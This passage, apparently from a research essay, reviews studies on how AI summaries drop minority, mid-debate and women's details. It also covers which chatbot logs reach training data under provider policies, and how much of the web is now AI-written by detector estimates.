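| Safety of the structure | 16 | Yes | 800 |
| Trade in nearby shops | 12 | Yes | 600 |
| Walking to school | 8 | Yes | 400 |
| Wheelchairs and prams | 6 | No | 300 |
| Medical appointments | 4 | No | 200 |
| History of the bridge | 2 | No | 100 |

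Each summary drops 12 comments out of 100. Across the fifty towns, residents make 5,000 comments, and the summaries contain none of the 600 about wheelchairs, medical appointments or the bridge's history, so someone who reads all fifty learns no more about those themes than someone who reads one.

This omission is due more to the rule for choosing comments than to the shortness of the summaries. If each summary quoted five comments drawn at random, about 90 per cent of the summaries would miss the bridge's history. But the chance that all fifty would miss it is only about 0.6 per cent, because each draw is independent, just as twenty clerks who decide independently will rarely all leave out a personal story.

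In real meetings, a theme that is minor in one town may dominate in the next, and assistants do not rank topics strictly by how many people raised them. Experiments are needed to find out whether assistants neglect uncommon views in practice.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports the largest test of this kind, with 18 models. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had several models summarise them. Other participants wrote their own opinion on a question and then rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers trained a small judge model on these ratings and used it to score all the later summaries between 0 and 1.

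To test how well the summaries represented minority views, they asked 1,000 new people about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI is changing life. They also asked each person whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than the rest. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. By comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in average overall score.

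People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used software to pick out opinions that differed in meaning from their neighbours, such as one from a person who used AI for help growing a kombucha culture. For most models, these opinions also fared worse, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly drawn groups of the same size, the difference was only 0.001 or 0.002.

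The two minorities hardly overlapped. Many people who felt alone in their opinion had written something ordinary and rather vague, such as that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, so the gap for this group may come partly from vagueness. The judge model's scores also correlated only loosely with human ratings, at about 0.48, though this was far better than the next-best model's 0.20 or so. The judge may score unusual opinions too low because its training data contained few like them, and the random groups would not reveal that. The finding is plausible, and it held across models from several companies, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

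### Speaking order, language and party

A debate has named speakers who take turns, which gives a summary more ways to be unfair. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested five models' summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small downloadable models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3.

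Cunningham and colleagues use a toy debate to show that standard measures of summary quality do not suit this purpose. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks it a waste of money and Ringo would prefer pastries. Two common similarity scores give a fair paraphrase a lower score than a summary that swaps John's and Paul's positions. The researchers instead used another model to extract what each summary attributed to a given speaker, and compared the result with the original speech. If the summary leaves a speaker out, there is nothing to extract. Three human annotators checked the extractions for 30 speakers and judged 96 per cent accurate.

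Speaking order affected the summaries more than the language of the speech did. The two Claude models represented early speakers best. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 did better with those at the end and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 was the least affected by order. On this evidence, the roofer's chance of appearing in the minutes could depend on whether he spoke first or seventh.

The language results are harder to interpret. The English summaries were less faithful to speakers of languages with little text online, as measured by the number of Wikipedia articles. The gap remained when the models worked from the Parliament's own English translations, so some of the loss may have occurred when the speeches were translated in 2005. Some may reflect the scoring software, which handles these languages less well. The sample also included few speeches in them.

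Most of the models covered left-of-centre parties more completely than other parties. The summaries mainly left out more of what the other parties said, rather than misreporting it more often. With Phi-4, this difference appeared only after Cunningham and colleagues reduced the effect of speaking order. Before that, its summaries left out too many speakers from every party for the difference to show.

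### The same facts in different words

A summary can also omit detail within a single sentence by replacing a specific phrase with a general one. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 descriptions of older people's needs written by social workers in London. Meta's Llama 3 produced a second version of each with only the gender swapped. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing almost 30,000 summaries.

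Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women, but those from Google's Gemma did, with about 5 per cent more terms for physical health and 8 per cent more for mental health when the person was a man. Gemma used the word "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

The paired examples are more striking than the totals. In one, the summary for the man lists delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the summary for the woman mentions a "healthcare journey" and "subsequent health complications". In another, the summary describes an 84-year-old man living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, but describes a woman with the same record as independent "despite her limitations".

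Rickman checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men by searching each summary for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in its source. The search found 18 cases across all four models, so the gap came mainly from details left out of the women's versions. A care manager who saw only one version would have no reason to doubt it, because it would agree with the file. Since councils allocate care by need, the wording could affect who gets help, although the study did not test any decisions.

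Both models date from 2024 and have only seven or eight billion parameters, and the source texts were at most 500 words long. Llama 3's clean result may not hold for other material, since Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias when it summarised content from Wikipedia. An office that wants to know how its assistant behaves has to test it on the kind of text the office handles.

The emphasis shifts much more when models write comments on the public's behalf. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations. For 558 proposals, they asked models how the rule should change and compared the answers with what people had told the agency. Personal experience made up 5.8 per cent of the claims in human comments and 0.8 per cent of those by GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Moral and other normative arguments fell from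 26.6 to 4.5 per cent, while procedural arguments rose from 15.7 to 60.3 per cent. People opposed a proposal outright in 30.4 per cent of their claims, compared with 5.1 per cent for the models.

This experiment tests simulated comments, not summaries of real ones. Spangher and colleagues worry that a summariser with the same habits would give an agency only "what the median lawyer would have said". This is a conjecture, and one of their results counts somewhat against it. Telling GPT-5 to write as a union or an advocacy group raised the share of its claims that matched a real one from 18.1 to only 20.3 per cent. Giving it facts from comments on other proposals raised the share to 24.7 per cent. They infer that the models lacked information more than instructions, and a summariser would have that information in the real comments.

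The result is more directly relevant to people who ask a chatbot to write their comments. If the roofer did that and forgot to mention the dialysis, the council would receive a competent paragraph about consultation procedure, and even a perfect summary of the meeting could not include his reason for coming.

### Comparisons with human note-takers

Most of these studies have no human baseline. Nobody asked people to summarise the tariff opinions, the parliamentary debates or the care records under the same conditions, so the gaps show how models fall short of even treatment, but human writers may fall short of it too. *DOCKET* does include a human baseline. When a model and a real commenter made a point about the same thing, they took the same side in 43 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 75 per cent for two human commenters.

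Models do well on some tests. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to list the issues in more than 25,000 California council meetings. As a check, a research assistant read the transcripts of seven meetings and listed the issues by hand. The model found 102 of the assistant's 133 issues. Several of those it missed were routine, such as the approval of a batch of uncontested items. Their tallies agreed for 48 of the 50 votes that both recorded. For one of the other two, the city's official minutes showed that the assistant was wrong.

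Many of the remaining misses were requests by individual residents. In Compton, the assistant had listed each speaker separately, including a man who asked for help finding his missing daughter and someone who wanted a city job. The model merged such requests into broader topics. Martin and Venugopal treat this as a difference in level of detail, which is reasonable, since they study policy issues and had asked for matters the council commented or voted on. But the same merging would remove the roofer, so a model can be good at recovering a council's business and still lose most of what residents said about their lives.

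In medicine, the few direct comparisons between AI and human notes have had mixed results. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares AI-generated notes with clinicians' notes from the same 18 outpatient appointments. Assessors rated the AI notes higher for thoroughness, at 4.56 out of 5 against 3.94, but slightly lower for accuracy, at 4.67 against 4.83. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the thoroughness result is plausible because busy doctors also leave things out. Omissions are common in existing intensive care documentation, according to *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a larger comparison with human scribes over 710 emergency visits. The AI notes were about as good for adults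 and worse for children, and physicians spent more time on their notes with the software than with a human scribe.

These comparisons measure how much people leave out but provide little evidence about whose details they omit. There are good reasons to expect human bias. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that local journalists favour conflict and drama over a council's routine work. The notes that Rickman used already contained a social worker's words, such as "dirty" and "rude". Because the gender-swap test starts from those notes, it cannot detect what the social workers played down.

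Hospitals could collect the missing figures, but the best-known evaluations have not published them. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of AI scribes in real use. None systematically compared how well AI and human notes preserved the patient's story, and none broke its results down by language and demographic group. Ekstrom chose the six as illustrations, so other evaluations may have reported these results. The missing breakdown matters because speech recognition is less accurate for some racial and dialect groups, and a scribe can only summarise the words it has recognised.

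### Attempts to reduce the losses

Cunningham and colleagues tested the easiest remedy, an instruction to give equal attention to all speakers, and found that it had no significant effect on the bias by speaking order in any of the five models.

Changing the procedure worked better. The model summarised each speech separately, under fixed headings for the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals, and then combined the results. In the more elaborate version, it merged the summaries heading by heading before writing the final text. This reduced the effect of speaking order in every model, probably because the first step handles each speech on its own instead of alongside fifty others. The differences by language and party remained. The method also takes many calls to the model instead of one, which a vendor of meeting software may not want to pay for.

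Clinical tools could be improved in simpler ways. The San Diego tool gave every department the same instructions, though an emergency physician and a family doctor look for different things in a chart. Kahl and colleagues suggest tailoring the instructions, but have not tested this. Another approach is to give the scribe video as well as audio. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that, in simulated medication histories, a scribe with video got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and only 10 of those were omissions. Those histories were checklists of drug names and doses, where everyone agrees on what belongs in the record, which is not the case for a public hearing.

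Yan and colleagues built their tool, VoicesView, so that readers can check its summaries. A user picks a topic, the software finds ten relevant comments from recorded council meetings, and a model summarises them, linking each statement to the comment behind it. The user can read that comment in full or watch the speaker make it. Among 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle, the share who felt that local government heard their voice rose from 28 to 46 per cent after they tried the tool. This result does not show how complete the summaries were.

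These links make fabrication easy to catch. They help less with omission, because the summary doesn't link to comments that the search did not return. VoicesView picks its ten comments from 647 in Ann Arbor and 1,292 in Seattle, and it excludes any shorter than 200 characters, mainly to remove remarks like "Can you hear me now?". For topics that users type in, a model writes an imaginary comment and the software looks for real ones that resemble it. This raised the share of relevant results from 49 to 84 per cent. But if the imaginary comments focus on procedure as much as those in *DOCKET* do, the search may favour residents who talk like officials. That is a guess, but Yan and colleagues could test it by comparing the ten comments with the ones left out. A resident who suspects that something is missing can also search again in other words, or watch the whole meeting if the city has kept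 the recording.

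## Which assistant logs reach training data, and whose lives they show

An AI summary or a chat can influence a later model only if a developer trains on it. Much of what people type into assistants at work isn't used for training, because providers promise business customers not to train on it without permission. For personal accounts, OpenAI trains on chats unless the user objects, and Anthropic and Google do so under settings the user controls. These chats contain health worries, homework and half-finished job applications, few of which would have reached an archive in the past. But many people type nothing of this kind into an assistant, and some type far more than others.

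### How a log gets into a corpus

Suppose the clerk in the footbridge story pastes the meeting transcript into a personal ChatGPT account to get a shorter summary. Under the default settings, OpenAI may train on both the transcript and ChatGPT's answer. Only the clerk can change those settings, so the fourteen speakers have no say. If the clerk then posts the answer on the town's website, any developer whose crawler copies the page may train on it too, regardless of the town's contract for its meeting software.

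More AI-written summaries probably reach training data through the public web than through the other route. Google tells its business customers that it trains its foundation language models "primarily on publicly available, crawlable data from the internet".

Developers can download WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public research collections that each contain roughly a million conversations with chatbots. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that the people in these collections had chosen an unusual interface over the ordinary app, so both collections lean towards technical users. Other researchers have collected chats that users shared publicly, which presumably lean towards what people thought worth showing others.

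There is little public evidence on how many licensed or leaked chats end up in training. A developer that bought a collection might keep the deal confidential, and one that used a leak would have good reason not to disclose it. Buying chats is feasible. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Clickworker, for their complete ChatGPT histories. This was a research project with ethics approval, but a company could recruit the same way.

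It is also unclear which stage of training uses the chats, because the companies mostly write about "training" or "improving" their models without naming a stage. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through "further training on the conversations people have with it", which suggests a stage after pretraining. At Google, reviewers read some consumer chats and suggest better responses, which the company uses to improve its models. A model may then learn more from the reviewer's answer than from the user's question. This kind of training probably affects how a model talks more than what it knows about people's lives, but the companies have not published enough to be sure.

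### What the four providers allow

The table draws on the companies' help pages from late 2026, mainly OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Microsoft's pages on the old and new versions of its Copilot app. An API is the interface other companies use to build a provider's models into their own software.

| Product | Does the company train on chats? | How long does it keep them? |
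|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes, unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare; OpenAI's API | Not by default | Depends on the organisation's settings |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Yes, if the user allows it | Up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training; deleted chats go within 30 days |
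| Claude for Work, Government, Education; Anthropic's API | The consumer training terms do not apply | Separate commercial terms |
| Gemini apps, personal account | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if a human has reviewed them; 72 hours if the setting is off |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Not without the customer's permission | Administrators choose: from 90 days to indefinitely in apps such as Gmail, up to 36 months in the Gemini app |
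| Microsoft Copilot, personal account, new app | Not for foundation models | In the user's chat history, which the user can delete |
| Microsoft Copilot, personal account, old app | Yes, unless the user opts out | 18 months by default |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot at work | Not for foundation models | Depends on the organisation's settings |

Excluding workplace accounts from training considerably limits the worry about AI-curated records. If the town holds its meeting in Teams, Microsoft doesn't train its foundation models on the prompts, the answers or the documents Copilot consults. Spoken meeting summaries aren't used for training either, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about meeting audio recap*. The meeting can still reach a model through the town's website or somebody's personal account, but the thousands of AI summaries that offices never publish should not.

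These contracts also mean that models learn about offices mostly from what offices publish. That was already true before anybody had an AI assistant, so the contracts only preserve an existing gap.

Some office work does get into training data, because people use personal plans for their jobs. One route is ChatGPT's "record mode", which transcribes meetings and writes notes on them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Record*, the company deletes the audio once it has the transcript and never trains on it. On a personal plan with the training setting on, however, it may train on the transcript and the notes. If the software mishears a speaker, the mistake can enter the training data after the audio, the only proof of the error, has been deleted. OpenAI also says that the feature works best in English, so speakers of other languages are more likely to have some of what they said lost.

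Defaults for training on consumer chats have moved in both directions. Anthropic did not train on them until 2025, when it asked users to decide by 8 October whether to allow it. Anyone who wanted to keep using Claude after that date had to choose. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents this as a choice, while heise online's *Opt-out required* told readers that they would have to object. Microsoft trained on conversations from its old consumer app unless the user opted out, but it does not train foundation models on prompts, responses or files from the version it released on 18 August 2026.

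A user who opts out can still send a chat to training by rating an answer. At OpenAI, a thumbs up or down may allow the company to train on the entire conversation. At Google, feedback can include the previous 24 hours of chats, which the company may keep for up to three years. People tend to rate answers that delight or annoy them, so rated chats are unlikely to be typical even of the people who sent them. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may also use chats that its systems flag for safety review to train the models its safeguards team uses.

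Deleting a chat does not always undo its use. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, except those it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Anthropic won't use a deleted chat in future training, but the chat stays in training runs already under way and in finished models. Courts can also require a company to keep chats longer, though OpenAI said one such order did not change its training rules.

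### Who is in the sample

OpenAI's public statistics cover almost exactly the people whose chats it can train on. Its analysis of 1.8 million conversations from July 2024 to December 2025 left out users who had opted out of training, users who gave an age under 18, and deleted content. *Signals individual data*, which contains its current figures, covers only personal plans, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. These omissions make the statistics a fairly good guide to what might end up in training, though a poor one to everything people do with ChatGPT.

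The sample is very large and has become more varied. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, estimated that about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study has the same main title.) A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of users at more than a billion. Over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Growth since 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia. Early users were mostly men, but people with typically female first names now account for most use.

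Even so, most of humanity does not use ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't offer it in China, and the company's rankings of use per person cover 144 countries. The balance of male and female users also varies widely by country. Use is most heavily male in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali, so a model that learned about family life there from chats would learn mainly from men's accounts. Anthropic found that use of Claude was heavily concentrated in high-income markets, according to reports cited by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella.

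Older people are harder to pick out in the statistics. OpenAI's August figures put everyone aged 35 and over in one group. That group's share of messages rose in nearly every country over the year, but the figures don't show how much of the growth, if any, came from pensioners rather than people of forty. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's oldest group starts at 36, and only a fifth of their participants were in it.

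Company rules also exclude whole countries from training data. Microsoft did not train on chats from users of its old Copilot app in Brazil, China (apart from Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. The company justifies training on chats partly by saying that more varied conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references. That argument is sensible, and it implies that the exclusions, whatever the legal reasons for them, left Nigerians with models that understood their languages and cultural references less well than they could have.

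*What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of Chatterji and colleagues' study, reports that 28.3 per cent of ChatGPT conversations sought practical guidance, 28.1 per cent involved writing and 21.3 per cent sought information. A relatively small share involved programming. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that only 1.9 per cent concerned relationships, feelings and personal reflection.

People seldom ask an assistant about things they already know how to do. A retired roofer with decades of experience has little reason to type what he knows into a chatbot, though his neighbour with a leak may ask it several questions. Chats are therefore likely to contain a lot about what puzzles people and little about their skills and routines. This is an inference, but it would apply even if everyone used an assistant.

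### Chats from four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's more detailed collection contains 202,590 whole conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, along with users' self-reported age and sex. The conversations date from December 2022 to February 2026. The researchers sorted them into the categories that OpenAI and Anthropic use in their own reports, then used software to group similar conversations without a preset list of topics.

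Personal matters made up 55 to 64 per cent of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as paid work. The grouping software found topics that the official categories had hidden. Indians and Brazilians often asked about health, while religion came up in Nigeria and Pakistan. Pakistani users also asked for translations between Urdu and English, Nigerians followed the news, and Brazilians used ChatGPT to reflect on themselves.

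The researchers also counted conversations in which people expressed views or feelings without asking for information or for a task to be done. The share of these conversations rose from a few per cent to roughly a fifth or more in every country, and the rise also appeared within individual users' histories. This is compatible with the 1.9 per cent in the earlier study because that figure refers to a topic, and somebody who expresses a feeling about a football result is still talking about football.

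The participants were not typical of their countries. They did paid online piecework, and many were students. They did not include people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp, a search engine or Gemini. About three quarters of the participants in India and Pakistan were men, while 55 per cent of those in Brazil were women. OpenAI, which guesses sex from first names, also finds that use leans male in Pakistan and female in Brazil, so these differences probably aren't just a result of using Clickworker.

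Heavy users also dominate the collection. Half of the participants had 60 conversations or fewer, but the average was 162. Based on the quartiles that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report, the least active quarter of participants supplied at most about 2 per cent of the conversations, and the most active quarter at least 58 per cent. A company that trains on chats without adjusting for this weights each person by how much they type. Newspapers and parliaments share this bias towards people with a lot to say, but a survey would not.

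### What the setting does to the text

People write differently to a machine than to a neighbour or a council. They leave out whatever the task doesn't need, so the roofer might type "bus times hospital Tuesday" and never mention the bridge. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite experiments in which people disclosed more to a virtual agent than to a person. Chats may therefore be franker but less detailed than letters. Which effect is stronger probably varies by subject, and finding out would require comparing the same people's chats with their other writing.

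The assistant also influences what users write next. If the roofer asks for help with a letter of objection and the assistant offers a paragraph on consultation procedure, his next message will probably be about consultation procedure. Providers train on the whole exchange, so the data includes both the assistant's replies and the user messages those replies may have shaped. The usage studies classify what users wanted but do not measure this effect. OpenAI reports that after six months people send 50 per cent more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The product may be changing what people say to it, or people may just have learned what it can do.

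Privacy measures remove some of the most personal material, often for good reasons. Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data before training, and OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information. For its old app, Microsoft listed names, addresses, phone numbers and "sensitive personal data" among the things it removed. The effect depends on what a filter treats as sensitive. A filter that deletes only names would keep a sentence about a wife who crosses a bridge three times a week for dialysis, while one that deletes health information would keep only that she crosses a bridge. The companies' short descriptions are not detailed enough to show which of these happens.

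Users do some of the filtering themselves. OpenAI's temporary chats and Anthropic's incognito chats stay out of training, and people presumably choose these modes for topics that embarrass or frighten them. Microsoft's old app warned users not to share anything about their religion or health that they did not want the company to use. Religion and health are two of the subjects that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's software revealed.

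Automated labels leave the text intact but limit what outsiders can learn about it. OpenAI's researchers did not read users' messages and instead used software to classify them after personal details had been removed. This protects users, but it means that the public learns about their conversations through a short list of categories. One of these, "Practical Guidance", covers both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a similar problem when they applied OpenAI's categories. To limit costs, they labelled each conversation from its first five exchanges, so a chat that begins with bus times and turns to kidney failure in the eighth exchange may be labelled as a chat about buses.

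### Do chats capture people whom older archives missed?

The best reply to all this is that chat logs should be compared with other records, not with a perfect record of human life. Booms's plan for documenting a society relied on published opinion, and macroappraisal relies on dealings with the state. Neither would have preserved a Nigerian student's question about scripture or a Brazilian woman's thoughts about her marriage. The roofer's wife never spoke at the meeting, but she may well have asked a chatbot how to get home from dialysis without the bridge. On this view, training a model on chats brings in many people whom the town's minutes, the local newspaper and most of the web left out.

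The growth of expressive chats in all four countries supports this view, as does the number of people who now use ChatGPT in languages other than English. But a company's training data are not open to the public. A historian cannot look up the wife's question, and Google will delete it by default after eighteen months. People who used Microsoft's old app will lose their chats unless they sign in to the new one by 31 December 2026.

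To test the reply, researchers could recruit people at random from households, including people who never use an assistant, and ask each to keep a month-long diary of what happened and what worried them. They would then collect the participants' chats and public posts, along with local news and the minutes of local meetings. For each source, they would calculate the share of diary events that appear in it, broken down by age, sex, language and income. They would calculate this for the raw chats and again after applying opt-outs and privacy filters like those the providers use.

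If the reply is right, chats should record people's lives better than the other sources do, especially the lives of people who hardly appear in those sources. If chats mostly show young, educated people who also post online, they mainly add material about people already covered. The study needs to include non-users, because recruiting only people with chats to donate would make the chats look more complete than they are. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have shown that more than a thousand people will hand over their histories for a modest payment. Adding a diary would be harder, and people willing to share both would be unusual, so the researchers would also need to find out what they could about those who refused.

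## How much of the web is written by AI, and how it differs from human text

The public web is the largest source of text for training language models, so what future models learn about the 2020s depends heavily on who writes web pages now. The most careful estimate available is that about a quarter of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. The share is higher among recent pages, which are the ones models are most likely to learn about recent events from.

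### From flagged pages to a percentage

Few web pages indicate whether AI wrote them, so researchers run a random sample through a detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a language model was involved. Some detectors are trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. Others measure how predictable a passage is, since language models tend to produce likely words.

Detectors wrongly flag some human pages (false positives) and miss some AI pages. The share of AI pages that a detector catches is its sensitivity. If *p* is the true share of AI pages, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of pages flagged, *q*, is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives the corrected estimate:

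*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

On English text, Open Pangram, a free detector, catches roughly 72 per cent of AI pages and wrongly flags roughly 4.5 per cent of human ones. The table applies these rates to two imaginary samples of 1,000 pages.

| | Early sample | Late sample |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with AI text | 20 | 240 |
| AI pages caught | 14 | 173 |
| Human pages wrongly flagged | 44 | 34 |
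| Total flagged | 58 | 207 |

In the early sample, the raw count is nearly three times the true figure, and humans wrote most of the flagged pages. In the late sample, the raw count is too low because the missed AI pages outnumber the false positives. Between the two samples, the true share rises by 22 percentage points and the raw share by only 15. A raw count can therefore exaggerate how much AI text there was at the start and understate how fast it grew.

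Error rates also differ between kinds of page. Among pages from before 2022, Open Pangram wrongly flagged as AI-written 5.2 per cent of English pages on .com addresses, 2.2 per cent of those on .edu, and 28.5 per cent of pages that mix English with another language. Applying a single correction to the whole web would make some groups look more dependent on AI than they are.

### A quarter of pages, with most of the growth on small sites

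In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) corrected for detector errors separately for different kinds of page. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. To measure false positives, they used snapshots from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models, so nearly every flag was a mistake. As a check, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of these early pages, and it flagged two. They measured sensitivity on collections of text known to involve AI. They then used a statistical model to estimate the error rates and the share of AI pages together, and weighted the results to match all the eligible pages in each snapshot.

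The estimated share for August 2026 is 23.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 22.9 to 24.4. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the model's main assumptions as true, including that the detectors' error rates changed only once, after 2021. Assuming they never changed gives an estimate of 27.7 per cent, but fits the data much worse. In recent snapshots, the second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the result depends mostly on Open Pangram. Outside English, Open Pangram caught just 36 per cent of the AI texts in the test collection, which came from models of about 2023. The estimate of 17.0 per cent for pages with no English is therefore less reliable than the estimate of 32.8 per cent for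 English-only pages.

The 23.6 per cent figure is a share of pages, not words, so a page that a person wrote and a chatbot corrected can count the same as one that a chatbot wrote entirely. The estimate also leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and anything Common Crawl cannot reach, including much of social media, so it misses much of what people write to each other.

Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a site. The top tier consists of a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 11.6 per cent of its pages contained AI text. In the bottom tier, which holds 90 per cent of all domains, 27.5 per cent of pages did. The difference hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for language, page length and type of address.

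The two lowest tiers, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a Louisville dog-walking service, a French roofing contractor and an Elks Lodge in Florida, account for 78.8 per cent of the growth since December 2021, but they also hold 70.5 per cent of the pages. A better comparison is growth within the tiers, which was 24 percentage points in the lowest two and 16 in the other four.

This pattern matters for the historical record because small sites often document things that no other source records. If the European Union's website stopped publishing or turned to boilerplate, historians would still have its official journal, its archives and the newspapers. But the rabbit breeder's website may be the only public account of the business, and if a chatbot writes it, the breeder's own way of describing the work may not survive.

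Small businesses probably explain more of the growth than clubs or personal sites do. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for sites that are mostly AI-written, judging each by 15 of its pages. They found many small service businesses, such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics, but few personal or organisational sites. A club may still use AI for an occasional announcement without using it to write most of its site. Many small sites also lack 15 pages of solid English prose, so this method cannot classify them.

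Some AI-written sites also invent authors. He and Govindan traced 18 sites on subjects such as recipes and home life to one advertising account. Together the sites hold more than 290,000 posts, and each credits every article to a single fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. On another site, an employee-benefits blog, the byline and the topics stayed the same for years while the posts became shorter and more formulaic. Someone who reads only the later posts cannot tell that the author, or the author's method, has changed.

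### All pages and new pages

Two other counts seem hard to reconcile with a figure of 24 per cent. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, and on 35 per cent of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) put the share among newly archived English sites at about 35 per cent by mid-2025.

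| Study | What it counted | Share | Corrected for detector errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All eligible pages, August 2026 | 23.6% | Yes |
| | English-only pages among these | 32.8% | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% | No |
| | Dated pages published since ChatGPT | 35% | No |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites, mid-2025 | About 35% | No |
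| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in January–July 2026 | 20.9% (mostly AI-written) | No, a lower bound |

Most of the disagreement comes from mixing old pages with new ones. A snapshot of the web taken in 2026 still contains recipes from 2009 and club newsletters from 2015, which no chatbot could have written. Pew's two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the pages in the snapshot are newer than ChatGPT and the detector wrongly flags about 1 per cent of the rest. This is only a rough check because, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, just 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset.

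The gap between Pew's 10 per cent and the 32.8 per cent for English-only pages is harder to explain, since both figures cover pages of all ages and come from Open Pangram. Pew did not correct for AI pages the detector missed. It also kept short pages, which less often contain AI text and which Visokay and colleagues excluded. The two teams set different detector thresholds. Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram would flag 13 to 19 per cent of English pages if they counted every page, as Pew did. They say this range brackets Pew's result, but Pew's figure falls below it, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

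The figures from Dolezal and colleagues and from Pew match at 35 per cent partly by coincidence. Dolezal and colleagues' figure is a year older. They took one page per site, which gives a dog-walking service the same weight as a national newspaper and probably raises the share. They also counted a page as new when the Internet Archive first captured it, though some of those pages were already years old, which probably lowers the share.

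AI's share of all web pages can grow faster even after its share of new pages has levelled off. Visokay and colleagues cite a count by the firm Graphite in which nearly half of new English articles were mainly AI-written, a share that was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. If new pages replace a quarter of the web each year, AI's share of the whole web can rise by at most about 6 points a year while its share of new pages is around 25 per cent, and by at most about 12 points a year once that share reaches 50 per cent and stays there.

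The share of new pages written by AI is the more relevant number for a model's picture of the present. A model learns about the 1990s partly from pages written long before chatbots, but it learns about the events of 2026 almost entirely from pages published in or after that year. A developer who favours fresh text will also collect a higher proportion of AI writing than 24 per cent.

These studies are not fully independent. Three of the four used detectors made by one company, Pangram, so a blind spot in its products would affect all three. He and Govindan used Binoculars, which is cheap enough to run on more than 100,000 sites but is failing on newer models. Their share of mostly AI-written sites peaked at 25 per cent in the first half of 2025 and then dipped. They suspect this is because the detector is missing more AI text, rather than because people are using AI less. In their tests,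 Binoculars missed every site written by GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and all 67 sites they made with the website builder Wix in September 2026. Pangram's commercial detector caught all the Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.
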